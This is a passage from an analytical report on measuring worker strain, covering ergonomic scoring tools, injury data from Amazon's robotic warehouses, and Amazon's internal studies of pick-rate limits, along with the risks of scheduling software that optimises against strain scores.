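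The original Strain Index was more reliable. Graben and colleagues reviewed 11 reliability studies of tools for the arm and hand and found consistently high agreement for the index, especially when raters worked in teams. The studies had only 5 to 15 raters each, though the recommended minimum is 30. As of 2021, nobody had tested agreement on the revised index, though its designers expected it to improve.

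### Scoring from cameras and sensors

Software can score posture in place of an observer. It locates the joints in each frame of a video, calculates the angles between them and looks up the score. Sensors strapped to the limbs supply similar angles without a camera. With either method, the same input always produces the same score, which removes disagreement between raters. Graben and colleagues left three studies of these methods out of their review for this reason, including one that calculated RULA scores with Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera, and checked them against an expert and a motion-capture laboratory.

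Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. RULA adds a point when the upper arm rises past 45 degrees. If the arm is really at 42 degrees and the software's errors have an assumed standard deviation of 5 degrees, the software will place the arm in the wrong band about 27% of the time. Over thousands of similar picks, these random errors mostly cancel out if the software averages the angles before looking up the score. But a steady bias, such as one caused by a shelf that always hides the elbow or a sensor that has slipped down the sleeve, doesn't cancel out and can push every score in a shift in the same direction.

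The larger gap is force, because a camera can film a hand closing on a box, but joint angles don't show how hard it grips. Garg and colleagues advise raters to try the task themselves, or at least watch workers directly, rather than judge force from video alone. In the American cohorts, force was the better predictor of carpal tunnel syndrome, and wrist posture, the input cameras supply most easily, did not predict it.

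Cameras are better at measuring timing. The Strain Index studies took frequency and duration from recordings, although trained people did the counting. At a picking station, the scheduler may not need a camera for this because it has a time stamp for every pick. The warehouse database may also contain the weight and shelf height of every item. Together, these records would cover load, height and frequency in the lifting equation, but how far the worker reaches and twists would still have to come from observation or sensors.

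### Before software optimises against a score

Ergonomists made these scores for people who inspect a job and then try to improve it. A scheduler would put the scores to a much harsher test, because it would search through thousands of arrangements for the one that lowers the score with the least loss of throughput.

A score of the strain a scheduler causes has to rise when the scheduler speeds people up, so RULA and REBA aren't enough on their own. It also has to rise when the same work is packed into shorter bursts. The lifting equation lets an analyst average intermittent lifting over 15 minutes, so 8 minutes at 10 lifts a minute followed by 7 minutes of light work counts as 5.33 lifts a minute. That convention is sensible for an inspector, but a scheduler could pack the same lifts into shorter bursts, up to the equation's ceiling of 15 lifts a minute, without changing the index.

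Averaging can also hide strain from posture. Waters and colleagues give the example of a job with two lifts, one from the floor and one from 60 inches (about 150 cm). Both are bad for the back, but their average height is 30 inches, the ideal, so an averaged score has no height penalty. A scheduler penalised on average height could alternate ankle-height and overhead shelves all day without penalty. NIOSH avoids this by starting with the most stressful task and adding the extra load from each of the others. *The Composite Strain Index (COSI) and Cumulative Strain Index (CUSI)* (2017) does the same for hand exertions and for workers who rotate between tasks. Software should use a combined score of this kind, so that an easy pick can't offset a bad one.

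It is harder to establish that a score is valid for an individual. Garg and colleagues state that their index is for groups who perform the same task and was never meant to give one worker's risk, but a scheduler assigns each shelf to a particular person. In the 2014 analysis, the risk of carpal tunnel syndrome rose by 32% with each decade of age among women and not at all among men, so two workers with the same score can face different risks. Adjusting the limit for age and sex would be more accurate, but it could lead the software to send more of the heavy work to young men. A common limit low enough for the more vulnerable workers would avoid that but somewhat reduce throughput.

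The shape of the risk curve also determines how a scheduler would distribute strain. In the 2021 validation, risk rose steadily up to an index of about 27, then levelled off in a range with little data. The pattern was similar for the 2001 ACGIH limit, with no extra risk above the main limit. One likely reason is that people who get hurt leave the hardest jobs, and those who remain are unusually robust. Workers in the pooled cohort had been with their companies for 7.6 years on average, and the psychosocial analysis found the highest rate of new cases among recent hires in their first three and a half years. Software fitted to the raw curve would count extra strain on an already overloaded worker as adding no risk, and would give one picker all the heavy shelves. The designer has to prevent this by setting a limit for each person or by making the penalty keep rising where the data run out.

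Finally, the score should be hard to improve without reducing the strain. The Revised Strain Index failed this test when snatched picks lowered it from 10.1 to 9.1, and a NASA-TLX total fails it when lower mental demand offsets greater time pressure. Workers may also shade their questionnaire answers once they know that the ratings affect their targets. Designers can guard against the loopholes they know about, for instance by setting a minimum time per pick.

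To catch unknown gaps in the strain score, it helps to keep at least one measure out of the objective, so that the software isn't optimizing it. Workers' own reports of discomfort are an inexpensive option. In *Does musculoskeletal discomfort at work predict future musculoskeletal pain?* (2008), workers without symptoms rated the discomfort in each part of the body six times during a working day, on a 10-point scale. Those who reached a rating of 2 at least once were more likely to have low-back pain later. If the strain score at a picking station stays flat for a month while discomfort climbs, the load has probably moved somewhere the score doesn't cover.

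## Injury records from Amazon's robotic warehouses

Amazon runs picking stations much like the one in the earlier examples. It had 15,000 warehouse robots in 2014 and 200,000 in 2019, and US employers have to log workers' injuries, so there are several years of records from buildings with and without robots. These records are the obvious place to look for load transfer. Researchers, journalists, a coalition of unions and Amazon have compared the two kinds of building, with contradictory results.

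### What changes in the job

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, a picker walks between fixed shelves and collects items. In a robotic one, the picker stands at a station while low wheeled robots bring the shelves. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site in Kent that uses one such robot, the Hercules. The robots remove most of the walking and some of the heavy lifting, but the picker still has to reach, grasp, scan and place items repeatedly.

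Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses also had to grab and scan as many as 400 items an hour, compared with about 100 in traditional warehouses, according to Carrier Management's (2020) summary of an investigation by the news outlet Reveal.

A picker who no longer walks can handle more items without hurrying, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean people work harder every minute. But walking also rested the hands and shoulders. In the earlier Revised Strain Index example, the picks scored 10.1 at 400 an hour and would score 2.7 at 100. The index covers only the hand and wrist, so it leaves out any benefit from the walking that robots save.

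Targets also limit Amazon workers' control over their pace. A report by the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) describes three requirements: a number of tasks per hour, a maximum time for each task (*takt time*), and a limit on time spent not actively working. Amazon says its workers have no quotas, but the committee calls this claim false.

One British worker told Fairwork (2025), a project that studies working conditions, that the robots "don't give you a chance to breathe sometimes".

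Two of Amazon's newer systems should lower posture scores. Amazon told Fortune (2024) that Sequoia presents goods between mid-thigh and mid-chest, which reduces crouching and high reaching. A robot arm called Vulcan handles the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units and leaves the rest to people, though Fortune (2025) reported it in only a couple of facilities. Neither system limits the pace of work, and if every pick comes from the middle shelves, the work also becomes more repetitive.

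### Fewer severe injuries, more sprains and strains

The most careful comparison is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023; published in ILR Review in 2025). The title refers to a television scene in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The paper uses annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020.

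Ravindran and colleagues classed injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, as severe if the worker missed work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to reassignment or light duty instead. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries.

Amazon didn't assign robots to buildings at random, so these figures could partly reflect other differences between the buildings, such as the goods they handle. The paper therefore includes a second test, based on the busy periods around Prime Day, Black Friday and the winter holidays. If pace causes the extra injuries, then sprains and strains should rise more in those weeks than cuts, fractures and bruises do, and the difference should be larger where there are robots. The method is a *triple difference*. With invented counts, it works like this:

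| Warehouse and injury type | Ordinary weeks | Peak weeks | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotic, sprains and strains | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Robotic, other injuries | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Traditional, sprains and strains | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Traditional, other injuries | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Subtracting the rise in other injuries leaves 5 extra strains at the robotic warehouse and 1 at the traditional one. The triple difference is 5 − 1 = 4. The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises all injuries in a building at peak, such as longer hours or crowding, and the second removes the effect of anything that raises strains everywhere at peak.

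In the real records, the triple difference was positive, meaning that strains rose disproportionately at robotic sites when the load was high. Ravindran and colleagues conclude that faster work explains at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. This is fairly good evidence, because the type of goods in a building can't easily explain a difference that widens in peak weeks. Temporary staff could explain it, though, if robotic sites take on more new people for the holidays and new people strain themselves more often. The test would then count some of their injuries as effects of the robots.

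The team also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (a traditional fulfilment centre). They also described pick rates sometimes two to three times as high, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample, but the posts fit the injury records well, with less exhaustion from walking and lifting and more strain from repetition.

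Whether injuries rose overall depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If S is the rate of severe injuries at a traditional warehouse and N the rate of non-severe ones, then

change in total = 0.77 × N − 0.40 × S

The total rises whenever N is more than about half of S. A realistic starting point comes from an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reported by the labour law blog OnLabor. In 2019, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% more than its traditional sites, which implies a rate of about 5.1 at the latter. The table applies the 40% and 77% changes to that traditional-site rate under four possible splits.

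| Traditional: severe + non-severe | Total per 100 workers | Robotic: severe + non-severe | Total per 100 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 + 1.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 + 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.6 + 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 + 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.7 + 3.4 | 5.1 | 1.0 + 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.0 + 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 + 7.3 | 7.9 |

With an even split, robots would mean about one fewer severe injury and two more non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Many people would accept that trade if "non-severe" meant a wrist that was sore for a week, but it's less attractive if the soreness develops into carpal tunnel syndrome, which can begin without any missed work.

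How well a hard limit protects workers therefore depends heavily on the outcome it measures. A company that capped only injuries causing missed workdays would have counted the robots as a success, and its scheduler could have kept raising the pace while sprains accumulated. George Mason University similarly notes that traditional safety metrics often focus on lost workdays and can miss chronic, repetitive injuries.

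Robots and quotas also arrived together, so the 77% is an estimate of the effect of robots as Amazon used them. Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of the robotics company RightHand Robotics, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from the urgency of fast delivery and that robots can meet that demand without putting it on workers. He has a commercial interest in robots, but he may well be right that this is possible. A warehouse could install the robots, keep the fall in severe injuries, and raise the quota only as much as the reduced walking allows, though it would lose some throughput.

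### Why the published figures disagree

| Source of the comparison | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | with missed days | 40% lower |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | without missed days | 77% higher |
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | with missed days or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | with missed days or restricted duties | 54% higher |
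| Amazon | 2022 | all recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | with lost time | 18% lower |
| Amazon | 2023 | "injuries" | 8.5% lower |

Reveal obtained internal records from more than 150 warehouses. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that injury rates also rose in each of the four years and that the comparison shows only a correlation. OnLabor recounts Reveal's finding that the rate of serious injuries at one building in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled after the robots arrived. Differences between buildings can't easily explain that increase, because it compares the same building before and after, though a single building is weak evidence.

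Much of the confusion comes from differing definitions of a serious injury. If a picker strains a shoulder and spends two weeks on light duty, Reveal and the Strategic Organizing Center count the injury as serious, while Ravindran and colleagues count it as non-severe. One analysis can therefore find fewer severe injuries at robotic sites while the others find a greater number of serious ones.

Different definitions can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the two results require incompatible ratios of non-severe to severe injuries at the same warehouses in the same years. The last row of the earlier table matches the union coalition's 7.9 only if non-severe injuries were four times as common as severe ones at traditional sites. Getting Amazon's 15% fall in recordable injuries from the same two percentages would require non-severe injuries to be only about a quarter as common as severe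 ones.

Amazon's figures begin after the other records end, and the company may have made robotic work safer in the meantime by changing equipment or training. Its equipment changes quickly. According to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon announced a system of robotic arms called Blue Jay in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026. But GeekWire, which published the 2022 figures, reports that Amazon didn't disclose how many sites it had counted or provide the same comparison for earlier years. Without the earlier years, outsiders can't tell whether robotic sites improved or Amazon counted differently from Reveal. If the 2023 figure also covers all recordable injuries, the robotic sites' advantage roughly halved in a year.

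Injury comparisons also depend on which warehouses are included. Shelf-carrying robots suit small items, and Amazon sends many bulky goods to warehouses without them. Including those warehouses makes robots look safer than they are, because people picking phone cases are compared with people lifting furniture. A few robotic warehouses with extreme injury rates can also raise the average and make robots look more dangerous. Engadget reports that BFI3, a robotic warehouse in DuPont, Washington, south of Seattle, had 22 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019. Testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats puts the building's rate at 23.9, about three times the average for robotic sites.

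Amazon disputed Reveal's use of the word "serious" and argued that the time it grants for recuperation inflates the numbers. That objection is reasonable when comparing Amazon with a company that sends injured people straight back to work, but it can't explain a gap between two groups of Amazon's own warehouses unless they grant time off differently.

Recording practice could affect Ravindran and colleagues' finding more. Whether an injury leads to missed days depends partly on whether the employer has a lighter job to offer. If robotic sites have more of those jobs, the same shoulder injury could count as severe in one building and non-severe in another, and some of the 40% fall in severe injuries would be relabelling. But relabelling doesn't change the total number of injuries, so it couldn't produce the disproportionate rise in strains during peak season.

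Some injuries are never recorded. Reveal found at least one warehouse that rewarded a run of incident-free shifts with pizza parties, which an employee described as "rewards for not reporting injuries" (Marketplace, 2020). *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports that 69% of the Amazon warehouse workers who answered a 2023 University of Illinois Chicago survey had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job. The survey had 1,484 respondents, 41% of whom reported an injury at work (Retail Brew, 2023). Workers in pain may have been more willing to answer, so these shares could be too high. But someone who stays home for two days without telling a supervisor why will not appear in any of the injury rates above. If fast, repetitive work causes more pain that people treat at home, the logs would especially understate the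 harm at robotic sites.

Amazon reported a lower injury rate for 2023. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) reports that Irene Tung of the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, examined the data and found that Amazon's warehouse workers still suffered a disproportionate share of the industry's injuries. Both can be true, because a rate can fall and still be higher than at other companies' warehouses. Neither finding separates the effect of robots from other causes of injury.

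All of these rates use working time as the denominator. The US formula is

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

where 200,000 is the hours that 100 full-time workers put in over a year. Dividing by items picked would give a more favourable result. If robotic sites have 54% more serious injuries per hour but pick two to three times as many items, they have roughly a quarter to a half fewer injuries per item. This is crude, because it applies the pickers' rate to everyone in the building, but it means that robots could reduce the number of people hurt in delivering a given volume of parcels while making each remaining job riskier. The hourly rate is the right one for measuring load transfer, because it follows what happens to a person over a year of work.

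The records support the conclusion that from 2016 to 2020, people who worked beside robots had more strain injuries, partly because the work was faster. They probably had fewer injuries that kept them home from work, though this is less certain. For later years, the claim that robotic sites are safer overall is based on Amazon's own summaries.

### Software that moves the workers

Robots change the work at each station, and newer software affects how many people work there. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises a June 2026 Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents about a program called Full Facility Load Balancing. About every three minutes, the software recalculates how many people each part of a warehouse needs as package volumes shift. It then flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier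 ones.

The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, or about $28 for each hour saved. The hours equal those of almost 3,500 full-time workers. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. It also said that managers stay in charge and that the tool only gives them information faster.

Nobody has published data on how the software affects workers' bodies, and the effect could go either way. Some of the hours saved would be time workers now spend resting while they wait for work. But moving people to a busy area could relieve those struggling there, and a worker who switches from picking to a job that uses other muscles may end the day less strained than one who picks for ten hours.

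Managers overrode the software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch it off, or found ways around it, according to documents and Slack messages cited in a second Business Insider report in July. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the details. Soon after the first test of enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

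Managers complained mostly about operations. They said the software reacted too strongly to brief dips in volume, pulled people away from urgent work and prevented managers from reassigning idle staff. Some wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect output, and Amazon's documents describe sites that concealed labour hours by editing time records. Although these managers were concerned with output rather than safety, the extra staff may have protected workers, since a team with one more person than it needs can work a little more slowly.

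In one complaint that did concern the body, a manager asked whether the software accounted for the fact that a 250-pound man of six foot three would be far better at "chasing" than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. A supervisor who knows both workers can allow for these differences. The manager was asking about productivity, but overlooking the differences would also matter for strain, because a move that is easy for one of these workers could overload the other.

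Amazon's plans would leave managers less room for such judgement. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document as stating that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and IT之家 reports that the year's success measures include fewer manual changes to staffing. According to the documents, Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers keep overriding it. That is a fair point about testing, but overrides are also evidence of what the model has missed. Amazon replied that the story's premise was wrong, that the pilot covers a small number of US sites, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It repeated that managers make the final decision.

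An earlier Amazon staffing program, AutoFlow, updated every 15 minutes and also overreacted to small changes, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. In 2019, Amazon began discouraging managers from overriding it.

No public account of Full Facility Load Balancing mentions a measure of strain among its inputs or limits. The enforcement Amazon has discussed would limit how far managers can depart from the recommendations, but would not cap how much the recommendations require of workers.

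Amazon was already planning to account for strain in 2021, when Jeff Bezos wrote in a letter to shareholders that the company was developing "automated staffing schedules" that would use "sophisticated algorithms" to rotate people between jobs that use different muscle groups, according to *Bezos's call for automated staffing schedules to reduce injuries* (DeGeurin, 2021). Full Facility Load Balancing already decides whom to move and when, so it would be a natural place for such a rule. The software would need a running total of each worker's exposure over the shift, which could be calculated with the Cumulative Strain Index, and a limit on that exposure that would hold even during busy hours. Amazon had also studied a limit on picking in internal projects called Soteria and Elderwand.

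## Amazon's internal studies of a limit on picking

In 2020 Amazon began Project Soteria, which searched its warehouse records for the causes of injuries. Project Elderwand followed a year or two later and proposed a maximum number of picks per shift, with software to enforce it. Most of what outsiders know about the two projects comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The committee's majority staff wrote it for their chairman, Bernie Sanders, with only part of the record. Amazon gave them eight internal documents on pace and injuries, with only one paper on Elderwand and no emails. The committee's *Appendix C* reproduces documents from Amazon, which don't always support the staff's or the company's interpretation of them.

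### Injuries after Amazon stopped monitoring rates

In March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States, injuries at Amazon's North American fulfilment centres began falling to the lowest level the company had seen. The total rate, which includes injuries that need only first aid, dropped from 30.4 per 100 full-time workers a year to 21.5. Within a few weeks, Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the end of April, and paused its write-ups, the formal warnings for slow or careless work that can lead to dismissal.

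The Soteria team tried to work out which changes had made the difference, using 42 variables on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. Injuries rose with the rate of work, the number of orders and the total weight a person lifted. At robotic sites, the chance of injury was 0.51% for workers without a write-up, 1.02% after a first write-up for slowness and 1.2% after a second or final one. Every 15 hours of available time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury. The team estimated that unlimited unpaid time off and a pause in write-ups together lowered the chance of injury by 42%.

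Those are large effects, but the changes came so close together that it's hard to separate their effects. Pay rose on 15 March, the write-ups stopped on 18 March, and social distancing began on 1 April. On 14 April, first-aid staff closed their offices and started treating people at their workstations, which probably discouraged some workers from reporting minor aches. Reduced reporting is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because recordable injuries, which need more than first aid, fell by 25%, close to the 29% fall in all injuries. The team also looked at another Amazon business unit, where no one could lose their job for breaking an attendance or rate rule. Injuries there fell by about 20% compared with 2019, against 40% at the fulfilment centres. Something other than the relaxed rules may therefore explain as much as half of the drop.

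The write-ups could also be a result of the injuries rather than a cause. A picker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a write-up for slowness and report the injury a week later, so the write-up comes first in the records even though the injury led to it. The time-off figures have the same problem, because people in pain use up their hours. Speed can't fully explain the link between write-ups and injuries, because write-ups for mistakes, which should make people slow down, were associated with a similar injury risk of 1.1%. The team suspected that the common cause was stress about losing the job.

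Soteria first recommended keeping the pause in write-ups and testing different amounts of time off. Amazon's leaders declined and asked for ways to cut injuries without reducing productivity. They accepted some smaller changes. The team suggested writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, and Amazon did this in October 2020 but later returned to 5%. According to the August 2020 Soteria paper, leaders also approved a plan to let workers earn unpaid time off week by week from 2021. The Senate HELP Committee concludes that Amazon gave no evidence of adopting any recommendation, and Amazon maintains that it never used Soteria, but the change to 3% appears to conflict with both claims.

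### Faster picking at the same predicted risk

The team's answer to the leaders' request was an optimisation problem:

maximise rate × hours × headcount

subject to predicted injury risk ≤ t

The team fitted one model to predict injuries from eight variables that managers could influence, and another to predict the pick rate that workers would reach under given conditions. It then set t, the hard limit on harm, at the current risk of 0.5% and searched for the combination with the highest output.

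| Variable, pickers at robotic sites | Current | Optimised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks per hour | 282.5 | 341.1 |
| Unpaid time off in hand (hours per quarter) | 7.4 | 52.7 |
| Workers written up | 0.52% | 4.26% |
| Headcount, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
| Hours worked per day | 9.93 | 10.00 |
| Voluntary time off (hours per week) | 0.79 | 2.84 |
| Fullness of the storage bins | 81.9% | 80.0% |
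| Social distancing score | 89.9% | 92.5% |

The committee's staff object that the project's aim had moved from reducing injuries to raising output without increasing injuries. Maximising output under an injury limit is a reasonable way to set up the problem, and a lower t could have produced slower, safer rates, but the solution is much harder to defend.

It multiplies write-ups by eight, although the same paper links a first write-up to a doubled risk of injury. It also leaves workers with 52.7 hours of unused unpaid time off, when Amazon granted 40 hours a quarter. The objective assigns no cost to labour, which helps to explain why headcount goes to its maximum. For packers, the method gave a rate 2.3 times the current one at the same risk, but the team conceded that this wasn't feasible across the different packing jobs it had grouped together. The 0.5% figure is also doubtful, because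 the paper labels it a daily risk, which would mean about one injury per full-time worker per year, several times the total rate that Amazon recorded.

This formula limits predicted injuries, so how well it protects workers depends on how accurate the prediction is. The committee's staff found no sign that Amazon adopted the rate of 341.

### Changing jobs and spacing out the shelves

Soteria also led to a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift in another job had 50% fewer MSDs. The average pick rate first fell from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start.

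If injuries rose in proportion to picks, spending a quarter less time at a rate of 260 would have cut them by 35%. The 50% fall could mean that the last hours of picking do more damage than the first, or it could be luck, since one building has few MSDs in three months. Amazon considered eight more sites for 2022. It has since said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it didn't show the committee any link with this trial. Earlier internal research had suggested a cap of 1,900 picks per shift, but Amazon chose to limit time in the job instead.

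By 2022 the team was recommending what Amazon calls *pod gapping*, which means waiting 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brings the next shelf. The effect on pace depends on how many items the picker takes from each shelf. If a picker takes three, at 12 seconds each, the rate is 300 items an hour. An extra 10 seconds between shelves lowers it to about 235, and an extra 15 seconds to about 212. A longer gap therefore needs a lower target. If the target stays at 300, a picker with the 10-second gap has less than nine seconds for each item, and may spend the gap recovering from the rush that it caused.

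Another Amazon team had meanwhile compared monthly injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation at robotic sites and weak or no correlation at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness later called the analysis unreliable because it didn't adjust for things like how long people had worked there, which is a fair criticism.

### Fewer injuries among faster workers

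Amazon asked Core AI, an internal group of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the case for longer gaps before trying them. The group analysed about 10 million worker-days of picking and 14 million of stowing (putting items onto shelves). Its 2022 paper, reproduced in *Appendix C*, contradicted Soteria. After adjusting for age, sex, length of service and site, the group found that faster workers had fewer recordable injuries. Someone working at 250 items an hour had nearly half the daily injury rate of someone working at 100.

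Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", meaning their intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that the less frail also tend to be more skilled and faster. The committee's staff read this as blaming workers for their injuries. As statistics, though, the idea is sensible, and it undermines the use that Amazon makes of the result. Consider two invented workers:

| Worker | At the slower pace | At the faster pace |
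| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | 250 an hour, 4% yearly risk | 300 an hour, 5% yearly risk |
| Less practised | 150 an hour, 7% yearly risk | 200 an hour, 8% yearly risk |

The practised worker is always faster and safer than the less practised one, yet each would be safer working 50 items an hour slower. Comparing the two workers would therefore make speed look protective, even though working faster puts both at greater risk.

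The group recognised this and warned against a causal reading. It said its result did not mean that Amazon could safely raise the pace. It also acknowledged that some people may slow down before they report an injury. Its data didn't follow anyone from one day to the next, so the group could neither identify those people nor check whether a fast month led to an injury later. A sore shoulder that slows someone down might inflate Soteria's write-up figures, but it would push Core AI's result in the opposite direction by making slow work look dangerous.

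The group also had no data on targets, and it noted that workers facing a high target might rush and get hurt more often. An experienced picker may be comfortable picking 300 items an hour while a new one strains to reach 200. Amazon bases its expectations on what each site's workers achieve in a given week, so the new picker can be slow and under pressure at the same time, but Core AI's data would show only the slow pace.

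To get around some of these problems, Core AI looked at days when a site was unexpectedly busy or quiet, when nearly everyone's pace changes, whatever their skill. This instrumental-variable method gave no clear answer. For pickers, slowing down by 10 items an hour was associated with 0.135 more recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, but the 95% interval ran from 0.313 fewer to 0.583 more. The method also measures only same-day effects, so it would miss tendon damage that builds up over six months.

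Core AI's results on shelf gaps were more favourable to Soteria than the group's conclusion suggests. Among pickers, gaps 10 to 15 seconds longer were associated with 0.2 to 0.3 fewer recordable injuries per 100 workers a year. Among stowers, they were associated with an increase of about the same size. Both associations were statistically significant, though neither came from an experiment. Core AI called the effects mixed and advised against a trial of longer gaps, and Amazon dropped it. A trial among pickers alone would have been reasonable given these results.

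The group recommended trying more paid breaks or more time off instead. But Amazon went on to test a short safety meeting, which it held every two weeks rather than every four for people in their first six months. The company concluded that the extra meetings reduced recordable MSDs.

In its public reply to the Senate report, Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and cites its economists' review. Core AI's paper tested the case for slowing the work, but not the recommendations on write-ups and time off, though one of the economists, Austin Nichols, challenged the write-up finding in testimony and thought Soteria had failed to control for confounding factors. Amazon also points out that its injury rates fell between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. If that's right, delivery times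 are a poor measure of how fast anyone picks, and the trend can't show whether picking faster causes injuries.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

Elderwand estimated the total compression that picking puts on the lower back over a shift, a running sum like those in fatigue models, and calculated how many picks would keep it below a recommended level. For robotic sites, the range started at 1,690 picks per ten-hour shift, and the project proposed 1,940, near the top of the range. With two half-hour breaks, that is about 216 picks an hour. The average picker was doing 2,398 a shift, or 266 an hour, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000 a shift. Some pickers told the committee's staff that Amazon expected 350 an hour. The staff couldn't find out how Amazon had chosen the recommended level of compression.

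According to the Elderwand paper, the limit would reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1%. That number looks like a cut in picks presented as a cut in injuries:

(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 458 ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

If compression adds up pick by pick, 19.1% fewer picks means 19.1% less compression. But compression measures exposure, and injuries would fall by 19.1% only if injury risk were proportional to the number of picks.

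Elderwand also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9% for every additional 100 picks per shift. By that estimate, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only 3 to 4%, about a fifth of the reported 19.1%. The two figures could agree if the 0.7 to 0.9% meant percentage points on a yearly risk of roughly 17 to 22%, but nothing in the committee's account indicates this. The paper also states that the average exceeds the recommended range by at least 19.1%, although 2,398 is 23.6% more than 1,940, so somebody seems to have used one percentage for two or three different quantities.

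Core AI's analysis can't show which estimate is closer, because both fall well inside its interval. A drop from 266 picks an hour to 216 is five times the change used in its calculation. Scaled to that drop, the interval runs from about 1.6 fewer recordable injuries per 100 workers a year to about 3 more. From the 2020 rate of 5.4, a 19.1% fall would mean about 1 fewer injury per 100 workers, and a 3% fall about 0.2 fewer.

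### Software that stops assigning work

To enforce the limit, Elderwand proposed adapting a program called Mind & Body Moments. Once an hour, the program shows pickers a message inviting them to stretch or breathe for 30 seconds. Amazon had approved it for more than 450 sites, although the Elderwand paper acknowledged that it hadn't reduced recordable MSDs. The new version would track each person's pace. If someone was on course to exceed 1,940 picks, the screen would stop assigning work and tell them to rest until the break was over.

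The breaks would have to provide far more rest than thirty-second pauses do. At 266 picks an hour, a worker reaches 1,940 after about seven hours and 17 minutes. To stay within the limit at that pace, the worker would need another hour and 43 minutes of rest over the shift, or more than 11 minutes in every hour. A worker at 350 an hour would need about 23 minutes in every hour.

The project team worried that a launch at 25 sites could have a "huge operational impact", so it proposed a small preliminary pilot. It would judge the pilot by how much the breaks disrupted operations and by any harm to workers or the customer experience. The team said in advance that the sample would be too small to confirm an effect on MSDs.

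Amazon reports that it ran the pilot to see whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected MSDs, and that the breaks proved "ineffective". Its lawyers told the committee that a witness had testified that the software couldn't enforce the upper limit because of the way it sampled people's work. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* also notes that the company told the committee it had dropped the limit for "technical reasons". If the testimony is accurate, the pilot tested a faulty program rather than the limit itself, and the injuries of any pickers who went over 1,940 can't show what would have happened had they stopped there.

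Some of the criticism of Amazon also goes too far. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* says the documented reason Amazon never enforced the limit was its potential effect on "customer experience." In the passages the committee quotes, that phrase is part of the test for the pilot's success. It shows what the team was told to care about, or at least what it thought its leaders cared about, but not why Amazon decided against the limit.

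Amazon had other ways to enforce a limit. It could have lowered the expected rates, as the committee's staff suggest. The software that sends the robots could also count each person's picks and hold back the next shelf once that person reached the limit, so the system that sets the pace would also enforce the limit.

Amazon says it already uses algorithms that direct workers to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that these reduce cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. If every pick put 5% less load on the back, the same total compression would allow about 2,040 picks instead of 1,940, still fewer than the average of 2,398.

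### A penalty and a limit at 216 picks an hour

Elderwand's number makes it possible to compare a penalty with a hard limit. The following model is an illustration and has nothing to do with how Amazon's software works. Suppose that a scheduler chooses a picker's hourly rate x, that each pick is worth v, and that the designer penalises any pace above 216. For x above 216, the scheduler maximises

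v · x − λ(x − 216)²

It raises the pace until one more pick adds as much to the penalty as it earns. That happens when v = 2λ(x − 216), so

x = 216 + v ÷ 2λ

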